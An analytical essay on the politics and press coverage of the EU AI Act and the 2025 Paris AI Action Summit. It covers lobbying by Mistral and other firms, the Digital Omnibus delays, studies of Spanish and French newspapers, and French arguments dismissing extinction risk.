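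The signatories used both frames in one sentence, writing that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and its technological sovereignty. They predicted that innovative companies would leave and investors would withdraw, opening a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. But they accepted that regulation was necessary, and they called safety tests before release, transparency and the labelling of AI-generated content essential matters to examine. They proposed a law limited to broad principles, with a specialised regulator working out the details in dialogue with business. Much of the disagreement was therefore about who would write the detailed rules, and when.

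The signatories also wanted a common framework with the United States. That makes sense for competitiveness, because it would put similar duties on American rivals, but it fits less well with sovereignty. One signatory, Yann LeCun, was chief AI scientist at Meta, an American company that the draft would have regulated.

Some headlines adopted the signatories' view. At the German technology site heise, the first half of Krempl and Hahn's headline, *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, attributed the warning to executives, but the second half, "EU AI Act Threatens Technological Sovereignty", presented it as fact. Fortune's headline, *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023), was more careful to present the gap as something executives feared, though it ended with "if the EU overregulates A.I.", which assumes that stricter rules would be excessive.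 The Next Web (2023) took a more ironic tone, calling the signatories "bigwigs".

The most critical account came later, from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels. It treats the letter as part of a corporate campaign and quotes O, who told a technology conference in 2022, when he was still a minister, that "we need more regulation". It also identifies who was making the prediction about Europe in heise's headline and what they stood to gain, which readers cannot learn from the headline. O's change of position is less damning than it looks, since Parliament added its rules on foundation models after he made that remark.

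On 29 June 2023, the French weekly Courrier international, which translates the foreign press, published two articles under the title *IA : l'Europe fait-elle bien de légiférer ?* ("Is Europe right to legislate?"). One was in favour of the law as a step in the right direction, and the other was against it as a brake on the economy.

The signatories also included Anne Bouverot, whom President Macron later made his envoy for the Paris AI summit. The heads of three publishing groups (Burda and Holtzbrinck in Germany and Schibsted in Norway) signed too, as did the head of Dassault Systèmes, whose main shareholder owns *Le Figaro*. This does not prove that newspapers favoured the letter, but some of their owners and managers were involved in the debate.

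### Mistral, Cédric O and the three-country paper

By the autumn, governments were supporting the campaign. At a meeting in Brussels on 9 November 2023, national officials spoke against any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the officials' opposition to a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their AI companies, especially Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Ten days after the meeting, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) revealed a joint paper by the three governments. They wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, with no sanctions at first.

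The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the proposal would carry no penalties at first, although the headline sounds like a call for more regulation. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German site about constitutional law, called the proposal "regulation-washing" because nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. Verfassungsblog describes the policy better, since "mandatory self-regulation" without sanctions isn't mandatory in any ordinary sense.

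In France, fourteen AI specialists used an article in *Le Monde* to attack the three governments' position. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and co-signatories, 2023) argued that weak rules for foundation models would hurt European industry. Such rules would let the models' developers escape responsibility for failures, leaving carmakers, hospitals and small companies responsible instead and dependent on the most powerful suppliers. The specialists also argued that meeting a strict standard would be a mark of trust for European developers and give them a competitive advantage. They offered no evidence that customers would pay for such a mark, but their point about shifting responsibility is strong.

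These critics also appealed to competitiveness, but in favour of regulation. Bengio had signed the statement on extinction six months earlier, yet the article warns of disinformation, fraud, cybersecurity accidents and threats to democracy, and doesn't mention extinction. The critics may have thought that industrial arguments would work better on a French government worried about Mistral.

Mistral had unusual access for a company with 22 employees. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, its representatives met a senior Commission official about two months after its creation, and it was invited to dinner with Macron. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the state's highest authority had made an announcement based on it the next. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times between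 June and November 2023, and pressed for a law that regulated the uses of AI but not the models themselves. The German government adopted that position. Polu's account and the timing make a fairly strong case that the companies changed government policy, though access alone doesn't prove influence.

O's role caused a separate dispute. According to the parliamentary transcript, he was a shareholder in Mistral through his consultancy and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. After he left office, the French authority for transparency in public life barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The bar lasted three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Members of parliament demanded an explanation of his investments. The digital minister, Jean-Noël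 Barrot, denied the allegations and said preventing conflicts of interest was the authority's job. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that O's shares earned him €23 million, but doesn't report any ruling that he broke the restrictions.

The final deal of December 2023 dropped most of the duties Parliament had wanted for general-purpose models, leaving mainly the documentation and systemic-risk rules. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the law was now "perfectly manageable". His comment makes it hard to blame the final Act for Mistral trailing OpenAI, though it doesn't show that the earlier draft would have been manageable too.

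The sovereignty part of the campaign looked worse in hindsight. Mistral was negotiating its partnership with Microsoft, an American company, while it lobbied, according to the headline of MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. A more innocent explanation is that a small company needed both lighter rules and a distributor.

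### From the Draghi report to the Digital Omnibus

The overregulation claim gained a more respected source in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. He criticised the number and complexity of the EU's digital laws, but he also blamed expensive energy, fragmented markets and a lack of risk capital, and called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. His report supports the view that regulation is one cause of Europe's weakness, but not that it matters more than money.

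In February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice president, attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the AI Act's main obligations took effect. Mistral's Mensch had earlier called the law manageable. The Commission publicly refused the request. In September, Draghi called for a pause on the rules for high-risk systems, and in November the Commission proposed one.

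On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the GDPR, that would reduce regulation to make Europe more competitive. A day earlier, at the Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, France and Germany had called for stronger action to keep digital markets open and fair, according to a French submission to the OECD. In that case, independence from American companies was an argument for more regulation.

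EU lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest and hurried them through. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release of 16 June, gives the final vote as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents national governments, approved them by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems. Some companies had correctly gambled on a delay, which meant that those that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to.

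The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans added by the Omnibus; older generators must mark their output as artificial |
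| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a "sandbox" for supervised testing |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices (previously August 2027) |

In early December 2026, the rules for general-purpose models apply in full, and most rules for high-risk systems are a year or more away. The new bans cover AI that produces sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the amendments also simplify paperwork for smaller companies and give the Commission's AI Office more power. The law firm concludes that companies have more time but not significantly less work. The GDPR amendments were still being negotiated when the firm wrote.

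Late technical standards are part of the reason for the delay. The Act lets companies demonstrate compliance by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard in October 2026. This supports the complaint that the EU set legal deadlines before it had worked out how companies could meet them, which is narrower than the usual claim that Europe regulates too much.

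Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Omnibus didn't go far enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, is more sympathetic to the Act in *EU AI Act implementation*, written for the AI research project ALFIE. Haynes introduces the Omnibus as a question of how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection, and gives the new bans as much space as the delays. Raposo comes closer to saying that Europe regulates too much, but both agree that the Act's basic structure has survived.

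News outlets abroad treated the delay as a sign of trouble. The Ukrainian business site Economichna Pravda used the headline *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* ("Something went wrong. The world's first regulation of artificial intelligence is being postponed"). According to the Korean report mentioned above, the rules would still burden European companies trying to catch up with American ones. Yet the summary of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) also uses the language of competition but puts Europe first, describing Brussels as "the world's top AI regulator".

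### Who Spanish newspapers quoted

Companies had far more access to EU officials than their critics did. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The best evidence on whether newspapers had the same imbalance comes from Spain. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) examined 306 items about the Act published in *El País*, *El Mundo*, *El Español* and *El Diario* between January 2020 and August 2024. With the help of software, it labelled passages using 58 themes and nine tones, and a passage could have several labels.

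| Theme | Passages |
|---|---|
| Risks in general | 488 |
| Human rights and European values | 450 |
| Benefits and opportunities | 247 |
| Corporate lobbying | 79 |
| Digital-rights campaigning | 62 |
| Digital sovereignty | 40 |
| Existential or philosophical risk | 32 |

Sovereignty appeared in about 1% of the 3,965 passages labelled by theme, and existential or philosophical risk in slightly fewer. These newspapers' coverage of the AI Act was mostly about rights and present harms. Critical passages (1,094) were about as common as positive ones (1,056), so there is little sign of general hostility to the law. The researchers didn't count the overregulation claim itself.

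*El Diario* often quoted digital-rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now. *El País* also quoted EDRi, *El Mundo* mentioned several groups but rarely quoted them directly, and *El Español* mentioned none. All four newspapers covered OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers compared only American companies, so their data can't show whether Spanish readers heard from Mistral. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez also found that only 49 passages had an explanatory tone, and that the coverage seemed to address politicians, experts and interested organisations more than the ordinary users the law is meant to protect.

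Their conclusion that coverage favoured the lobbyists' perspective goes beyond their evidence. A passage about lobbying may well be an exposé, and they found that such passages often dealt with AI's risks or with companies obstructing the law. The difference between 79 and 62 is also small enough to be chance. A more troubling finding is that their two categories almost never appeared together, so a reader could learn what companies wanted from one article and what campaigners wanted from another without seeing either side respond to the other.

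The coding is hard to check because the researchers reached their reported 100% agreement only after several rounds of discussion. That figure doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same label.

### French newspapers and the European Union

French complaints about AI rules may just be a new version of an old irritation with Brussels. Jehle and Le Gallo (2026), two economists at the Banque de France, the central bank, measured that irritation in *Twenty years of press articles on the European Union*. They used a language model to find almost 400,000 articles mainly about European affairs, published in 126 French newspapers and magazines between January 2005 and June 2023. The model labelled 36% of them negative towards the EU, 30% positive and 34% neutral. For each month, the economists subtracted the negative share from the positive share to get an index.

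The index was near zero before the financial crisis. It reached its lowest point in December 2011, during the debt crisis, when 55% of articles were negative and 20% positive, a score of −35. It then recovered unevenly, fell again in 2018 and 2019, and has been stable since 2021 at a higher level than before the crisis. Positive articles slightly outnumbered negative ones in the most recent period.

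The index was not falling while the EU was drafting the AI Act. It should have been if hostility to AI rules had spread from a growing dislike of the EU. The organised campaign by executives and companies better explains the arguments of 2023.

The data stop in the month of the executives' letter, though, so they don't cover the three-country paper, the Draghi report or the Omnibus. An overall index can also hide opposing trends. The most common subjects were elections, student exchanges and farming, and a newspaper can praise the Erasmus exchange programme while criticising the AI Act. Nobody has measured whether French newspapers became more hostile to AI rules.

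In a related paper, Le Gallo and Jehle compared their index with the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and found that public opinion followed a different course from the press. The EU's image among French people fell during the same crises but never fully recovered. It has been roughly stable since 2015, so it doesn't show a recent decline either. A politician who attacks Brussels over AI may still find voters more receptive than the tone of the newspapers suggests.

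## The Paris AI Action Summit and how it was reported

France hosted the third in a series of world AI summits on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. About 1,500 guests gathered in the Grand Palais in Paris, including heads of government, scientists, trade unionists and the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Mistral. President Macron wanted to show investors that France could compete in AI. Some guests had come to continue earlier talks about keeping advanced AI under control, and several of them left angry.

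### From "safety" to "action"

Britain held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on the most advanced models and on dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control. The results included a declaration by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the first government institutes for testing AI models, according to Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025), a commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to set up their own institutes, and AI companies signed commitments to identify and prevent risks.

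France named its meeting the AI Action Summit. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing five days before the opening, lists five tracks:

- AI in the public interest
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

Safety was the subject of the whole first summit, but in Paris it was part of the trust track, one of five. The European Commission's president acknowledged the change on the second day in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She called the meeting the third summit on AI safety, then said that this one was focused on action.

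Recent events encouraged people to see the summit as part of a race. On 21 January, President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. A week later, people were talking about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that said it had trained its chatbot for only $6 million. *Game changers stratégiques (IA, géopolitique, innovation)* (Appert, 2026) records a talk in which Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, said she had understood the first announcement as the Americans telling everyone else that competing was pointless, and the second as the Chinese replying that it was still possible to compete. She said France and Europe believed there was room for a third way.

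At the parliamentary hearing, deputies from the far left, the Greens and the hard right all asked about sovereignty. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, told them that AI was first of all "un enjeu de récit", a contest over the story told about it. He contrasted techno-optimists with alarmists who stress potentially existential risks, and said their rivalry had become a debate over innovation versus regulation.

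In the hosts' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron's editorial calls the future of AI a matter "of sovereignty and strategic independence" and says that France must support its talents and businesses so that it can lead. The kit also praises France as the world's leading destination for foreign investment in AI. Its list of companies with laboratories or offices there includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which readers worried about dependence on American suppliers could see as a warning.

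Journalists had good reason to check the kit's figures. According to its chapter describing France as a global leader, French AI start-ups raised more than €3.2 billion in 2023 and €1.9 billion in 2024, a fall of about 40% if both figures measure the same thing. A deputy at the hearing gave €7.5 billion for 2024, almost four times as much, so the two 2024 figures are probably based on different definitions of an AI start-up.

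### Anne Bouverot and science fiction

Bouverot opened the summit by saying that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI, according to *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. This became the most disputed remark of the two days. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the opening address had told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, also describes the remark as a dismissal of existential risk.

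The quoted words don't mention existential risk, and they can be read more innocently. Many people know AI from films, and a government that wants them to use it might prefer to show them software for hospitals. What Bouverot said in French at the hearing fits this reading. She told deputies that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see that it "n'est pas de la science-fiction, mais un outil concret" (is not science fiction but a concrete tool), with advantages and drawbacks. Later, when a deputy asked about pupils using ChatGPT, she thanked the deputy for moving the discussion from science fiction to concrete cases. In the press kit, she promised to "demystify" AI and move from science fiction to reality.

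But the critics were right about Bouverot's opinion. In an interview before the summit, she said there was currently no evidence that an AI system could escape human control, and described the period around Bletchley as a bit of a science-fiction moment. Only reporters who knew about the interview could reasonably treat her opening line as a comment on extinction risk.

In a June 2025 talk that Appert records, Bouverot listed weaker ties between individuals, disinformation, the loss of professional skills and "la perte de souveraineté numérique" (the loss of digital sovereignty) among the main risks that people raise. She did not list humans losing control of AI.

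Bouverot had treated science fiction as something to leave behind, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used the same phrase at the summit to describe something that had come true. In a speech published by the United Nations, he said that AI had gone from "the stuff of science fiction" to a powerful force in what seemed like the blink of an eye, and that the world was not ready.

### The money and the speeches

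On the eve of the summit, Macron announced that private companies would invest €109 billion in AI in France in the coming years. He repeated the figure to investors at the end of the first day, in a speech published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He said the sum was on the same scale as recent American announcements, relative to the size of each country.

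Macron's comparison holds up per person, since the French pledges come to about €1,600 for each inhabitant and Stargate to about €1,400 for each American. But he was comparing all the pledges made for France with a single American project, and other American companies were also spending enormous sums. Both figures were also promises. Bouverot later said that Stargate's backers probably had only a tenth of the money they had promised, but she didn't reduce the €109 billion in the same way.

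Macron spent the rest of the speech promoting France. He said it trained 40,000 data scientists a year and would train 100,000, and that it had 35 sites ready for data centres and enough nuclear electricity to export 90 terawatt-hours a year. A friend across the ocean might say "drill, baby, drill", he said, but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". He promised that France would approve data centres as quickly as it had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He also promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children, and said that heads of state would discuss "smart regulation" the next day. He didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

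Macron didn't use the word "sovereignty" either, although it is central to his editorial in the press kit. He told investors that France was "back in the race" and urged European companies to buy European, then immediately reassured the Americans and Asians in the room that he had nothing against their products. He presented AI to investors as a race that France could win, while stressing independence to the press. Reporters could quote him in support of either frame, but the €109 billion fitted the competitiveness frame much better because part of it was foreign money.

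Ursula von der Leyen announced the European figure of €200 billion on 11 February. Bouverot later dated the announcement to the 10th, but in his speech that day Macron referred to it as still to come. Bouverot described an initiative to "mobilise" investment, most of which was to come from businesses. RUSI calls it an investment fund, which suggests money the EU already had. Torchio divides the total into €58 billion of public funds and €150 billion pledged by 70 European companies, which adds up to slightly more than the official sum. On either total, about three-quarters of the money was investment that companies had pledged but not yet made.

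Vice President Vance spoke the same day. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that hand-wringing about it would not win the future. He attacked burdensome regulation, promised the United States would keep its lead, and presented his country as the partner of choice for others. Bouverot called the speech "très agressif".

Vance's tone made his attack on regulation seem more at odds with the summit than it was. Mistral's founders had made a similar complaint about the AI Act in 2023, and Macron had promised the evening before to simplify European rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world". Vance and Macron disagreed less about loosening regulation than about who should benefit from it. Macron would have achieved only part of what he wanted if Europe loosened its rules and kept buying American AI, an outcome that would have satisfied Vance.

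### Who signed the statement

In the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories agreed that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and that innovation should thrive without a few companies dominating the market. They set up a platform for public-interest AI and welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, but added no new ones. The English version uses the word "risks" only once, in reference to the integrity of information. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, nor does it mention sovereignty, the French government's favourite theme.

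News reports gave 58, 60 or 61 signatories, and the official documents account for most of the difference. The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, 60 signatories in all. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada has the same list. The English version released the same day looks like an earlier draft. It has 58 numbered country entries but includes Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, then adds 15 organisations, such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face.

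Reuters reported that the Élysée had said more countries could still sign, and the reported count later rose to 61. On 12 February, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributed that figure to the Élysée. A day later, Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two international bodies.

| List or report | Countries | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Élysée, English release, 11 February | 57 (58 lines, with Estonia twice) | 15 |
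| Élysée, French text, 11 February | 58 | 2 |
| Climate Action, 13 February | 61 | 2 |

The best count for the day of the summit is therefore 60 signatories, 58 of them countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) correctly reported 58 countries. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) has the right number in its headline, but its text wrongly says that China refused to sign. China did sign, and this was one of the more important facts of the day.

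Britain and the United States, the two main countries that didn't sign the summit statement, seem to have had different reasons, though headlines usually put them together. The British government said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no immediate explanation. RUSI mentions speculation that the Trump administration disliked the language about diversity and inclusion, and cites a report in *The Times* of London that Washington had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. Torchio also reports these three objections.

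If that was the American position, France gave way on only one of the three. The statement refers several times to the UN and to sustainability, and Bouverot said later that she had put the environment on the agenda despite American opposition. There is no comparable account of French officials fighting to keep a mention of extinction risk, and it isn't clear that they ever had a draft that included one. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025) shows that the text was already circulating among EU governments on 7 February, and Transformer reports that the final version was identical to a draft leaked the week before. Given what Bouverot had said about loss of control, the French may not have needed persuading to leave extinction risk out.

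Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Paris list of 11 February. Their absence doesn't prove that they refused. The other 22 Bletchley countries signed in Paris.

### Where the safety report was discussed

Governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international scientific report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. It was meant to do for AI what the UN's climate assessments do for global warming. An interim version appeared at Seoul, and the full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, in time for Paris.

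The report's authors discussed it at a summit side event, in what both RUSI and Transformer call a back room. AI companies had presented their safety plans at the earlier summits. This time, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participants hastily organised those presentations, and others on emerging security threats, in hotels around Paris. The summit's final statement doesn't mention the report.

Both accounts come from people who wanted the summit to focus on safety, but a friendlier observer noticed the same mismatch. A summit report hosted by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls Bengio's work "somewhat out of kilter" with the pragmatic approach of the organisers, who were looking for "tools not rules". It also repeats a joke by a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, who suggested "TL;DR" (too long, didn't read) as a verdict on Bengio's document.

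The choice of room affected coverage as well as diplomacy. Journalists at a summit mostly follow the main stage, where presidents and chief executives speak on a published timetable. A reporter who wanted to write about loss of control of AI had to look outside that programme for people discussing it.

### Nine reports from the week

The openings of nine reports from the week of the summit give some idea of what journalists considered important, because editors open with what they want every reader to learn. The comparison is only illustrative, and none of the nine comes from *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Les Échos* or *Libération*, or from a German or Spanish newspaper, so they cannot show how those newspapers framed the summit.

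Two of the nine are from Pakistan. Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris*, which carries an AFP credit, covers a scientific meeting on 6 February. The News' *World and tech leaders grapple with AI challenges at Paris summit* covers the first day. The others include Milmo's *‘Engine of inequality’* (2025), from the British newspaper *The Guardian*, and *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), from the American news site Axios. The only French publication is *Le Quotidien de l'Art*, an art-trade paper, with a piece by Pillaudin dated 13 February.

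| Report | Subject of the opening | Who appears first |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn (Pakistan) | Experts debate AI's threats and promise | Yann LeCun |
| The News (Pakistan) | Leaders seek common ground while powers race | Macron, Narendra Modi, Vance |
| Milmo (Britain) | Inequality and the environment | Bouverot |
| Xinhua (China) | Global governance of AI | Bouverot |
| Reuters (international) | The US and Britain have not signed | A British government spokesperson |
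| The Brussels Times (Belgium) | 58 countries sign without the US and Britain | The signatory governments |
| AL24 News (Algeria) | 61 countries sign | The Élysée |
| Axios (United States) | Opportunities outweigh threats | Sundar Pichai of Google, Arthur Mensch of Mistral |
| Pillaudin (France) | The investment race left little for culture | Artists whose work was on the screens |

None of these openings mentions extinction or loss of control. Axios comes closest with "doom is nigh" in its headline, but it presents the phrase as a slogan the summit had replaced. Its article describes AI's dangers as ranging "from job losses to climate impacts", which leaves out the main danger discussed at Bletchley.

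Three openings present AI as a race. Dawn reports that Paris wanted to keep France and Europe "on the map as credible contenders". The News describes global powers racing for leading roles. Pillaudin uses the image to complain that a race worth hundreds of billions had crowded out concrete announcements for the arts. Three others lead with the signatures, a natural choice for a news agency because a refusal to sign is clear and quick to confirm.

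Two reports of Bouverot's opening speech give different impressions of her because they lead with different parts of it. Xinhua first quoted her sentence about science fiction, and someone who read only that report might take her for an enthusiast impatient with imaginary fears. Milmo led with her warning that AI's current environmental trajectory is unsustainable, which makes her sound like an official worried about AI's effects. Both reports were accurate, but neither opening explains that she had apparently decided one kind of danger was real and another was not.

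Axios gives the fullest account of who had a say. It first quotes Pichai, who told the audience that the biggest risk could be "missing out", then Mensch, who wanted Europeans to adopt AI faster, followed by Macron and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Christy Hoffman, the head of an international trade union federation, then warns that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years. Bengio, quoted near the end, wrote that the summit had missed an opportunity because AI poses major risks on a timescale that requires leaders to take them much more seriously.

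The article's last quotation is from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who called for more urgency and named three subjects for the next summit: the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic transitions. Even in his list, competitiveness comes first, although Amodei speaks for an American company and presumably disagrees with Macron about who should lead.

Other British newspapers paid more attention to what was missing from the statement. According to *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025), the *Financial Times* reported the anger of safety advocates. *The Times* published the story about American objections to the text. Both had people willing to complain on the record or officials willing to talk. Without them, the omission would have been hard to turn into news, because nobody announces that a statement doesn't mention extinction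 the way a government announces €109 billion in a speech.

MacCarthy thought most coverage was about innovation defeating regulation. He gives no count, and the nine openings don't confirm it, since none is mainly about regulation. His impression may still be correct for the American and British press, where Vance's speech was a bigger story.

### Was Paris right to move on from Bletchley?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the change. In his account, politicians after 2023 were embarrassed to endorse the fear of extinction but afraid to dismiss it, so they adopted the vague phrase "AI safety" to cover both that fear and more practical concerns. He thinks this harmed the practical work, because government institutes that tested whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks looked like places for speculating about human extinction.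 Paris gave governments a chance to separate the practical work from that speculation. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which MacCarthy took as a good sign.

He is right that "safety" had come to mean too many things, and that a summit about extinction leaves out much that matters to people now. According to Bouverot, the Bletchley summit didn't cover AI's energy use at all. But he exaggerates when he writes that the Seoul summit excluded almost every other concern, since Torchio reports that it had already widened the discussion to innovation and inclusivity.

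MacCarthy's argument also fits the Paris statement badly. He lists chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and offensive cyberattacks among the real and urgent risks, but only disinformation has a clear counterpart in the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, found that discussion of present harms was also "notably muted". The summit set aside remote dangers much more thoroughly than it took up urgent ones. MacCarthy regretted that Britain and the United States hadn't signed, but Britain objected that the text avoided hard questions about national security, and someone with his priorities might be expected to object on similar grounds.

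Critics argue that France disrupted a process that had been working. According to RUSI and Transformer, Bletchley and Seoul had each produced something to build on at the next meeting: a scientific report, company safety plans, and promises to define unacceptable risks. They say the Paris summit did not follow up on these. Transformer blames national self-interest and describes endless promotion of Mistral and other French start-ups. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, told the newsletter that the leaked draft's omission of catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*.

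This is persuasive about the summit itself, but less so about the whole Bletchley process, parts of which continued elsewhere. France had set up its own AI safety institute shortly before the meeting, as it had promised at Seoul, and the British institute kept testing models under its new name. France also didn't cause the change of government in Washington. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were shifting.

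A different host might have got a stronger text, although weak texts are usually defended on the grounds that stronger ones would lose signatures. The United States was the country most opposed to mentioning existential risk, and it didn't sign anyway, so leaving it out gained nothing from Washington. China, India and Brazil did sign, and Torchio points out that all three had acknowledged the risks of AI. Most of the 58 signatories might have accepted a sentence on loss of control, since many had already endorsed stronger language at Bletchley. This is speculation, but it suggests that American pressure isn't a sufficient excuse for the weak text.

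Torchio is harder to classify than the other critics. She calls Macron's wider agenda commendable and welcomes the investments, but describes the lack of safety commitments as a real failure. She advises Europe to use the new interest in growth to attract talent and money while enforcing its own laws. She accepts the competitiveness frame and argues that strict rules can help Europe compete. Bengio and his co-signatories had made the same argument to the French government in 2023.

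Ó hÉigeartaigh advises against trying to bring Bletchley's goals back at the next summit, in India, because mixing extreme risks with inequality, diversity and economic growth would produce weak results on all of them. He thinks governments should deal with the most dangerous models separately, through specialist institutes and narrower agreements. MacCarthy also wants specialist institutes that test advanced models, and thinks the broad label of "safety" got in their way. Their remaining disagreement is over loss of control, which MacCarthy would leave out of the tests and Ó hÉigeartaigh would put near the top of the list.

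## The arguments made in France against extinction risk

People in France who dismiss extinction risk mostly use four arguments: that the scenarios are science fiction, that discussing them distracts from present harms, that the warnings serve the American companies that issue them, and that a cautious Europe would only let others take the lead. The first two are older than the current debate about sovereignty and would make as much sense in a country with no AI industry. The last two, at least in their usual French form, rely on the idea of sovereignty because they depend on which country a developer comes from.

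Arthur Mensch used the first three of these arguments in one interview. *Le Monde* and the radio station France Inter questioned him on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in New Delhi, and *Le Monde* reported his answers in English in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the summit that "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, and had proposed an international agency like the one for atomic energy. In January, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including its use to create biological weapons. Mensch replied that such warnings were mostly "distraction tactics" and that the extreme risks were "still science fiction". He said that the real danger in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote, and that the people talking about extreme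 risks owned the tools for it.

The label "science fiction" fits Altman's warning better than Amodei's, which is that a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a virus. The chatbot would have to provide enough knowledge of biology, but it wouldn't need aims of its own.

Mensch had already expressed this opinion in April 2024, when he described the industry's fascination with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work) as "very religious", according to Fortune (2024). He also told the *New York Times* that it wasn't safe to let American competitors set the ground rules for AI, and that a "European champion" was needed.

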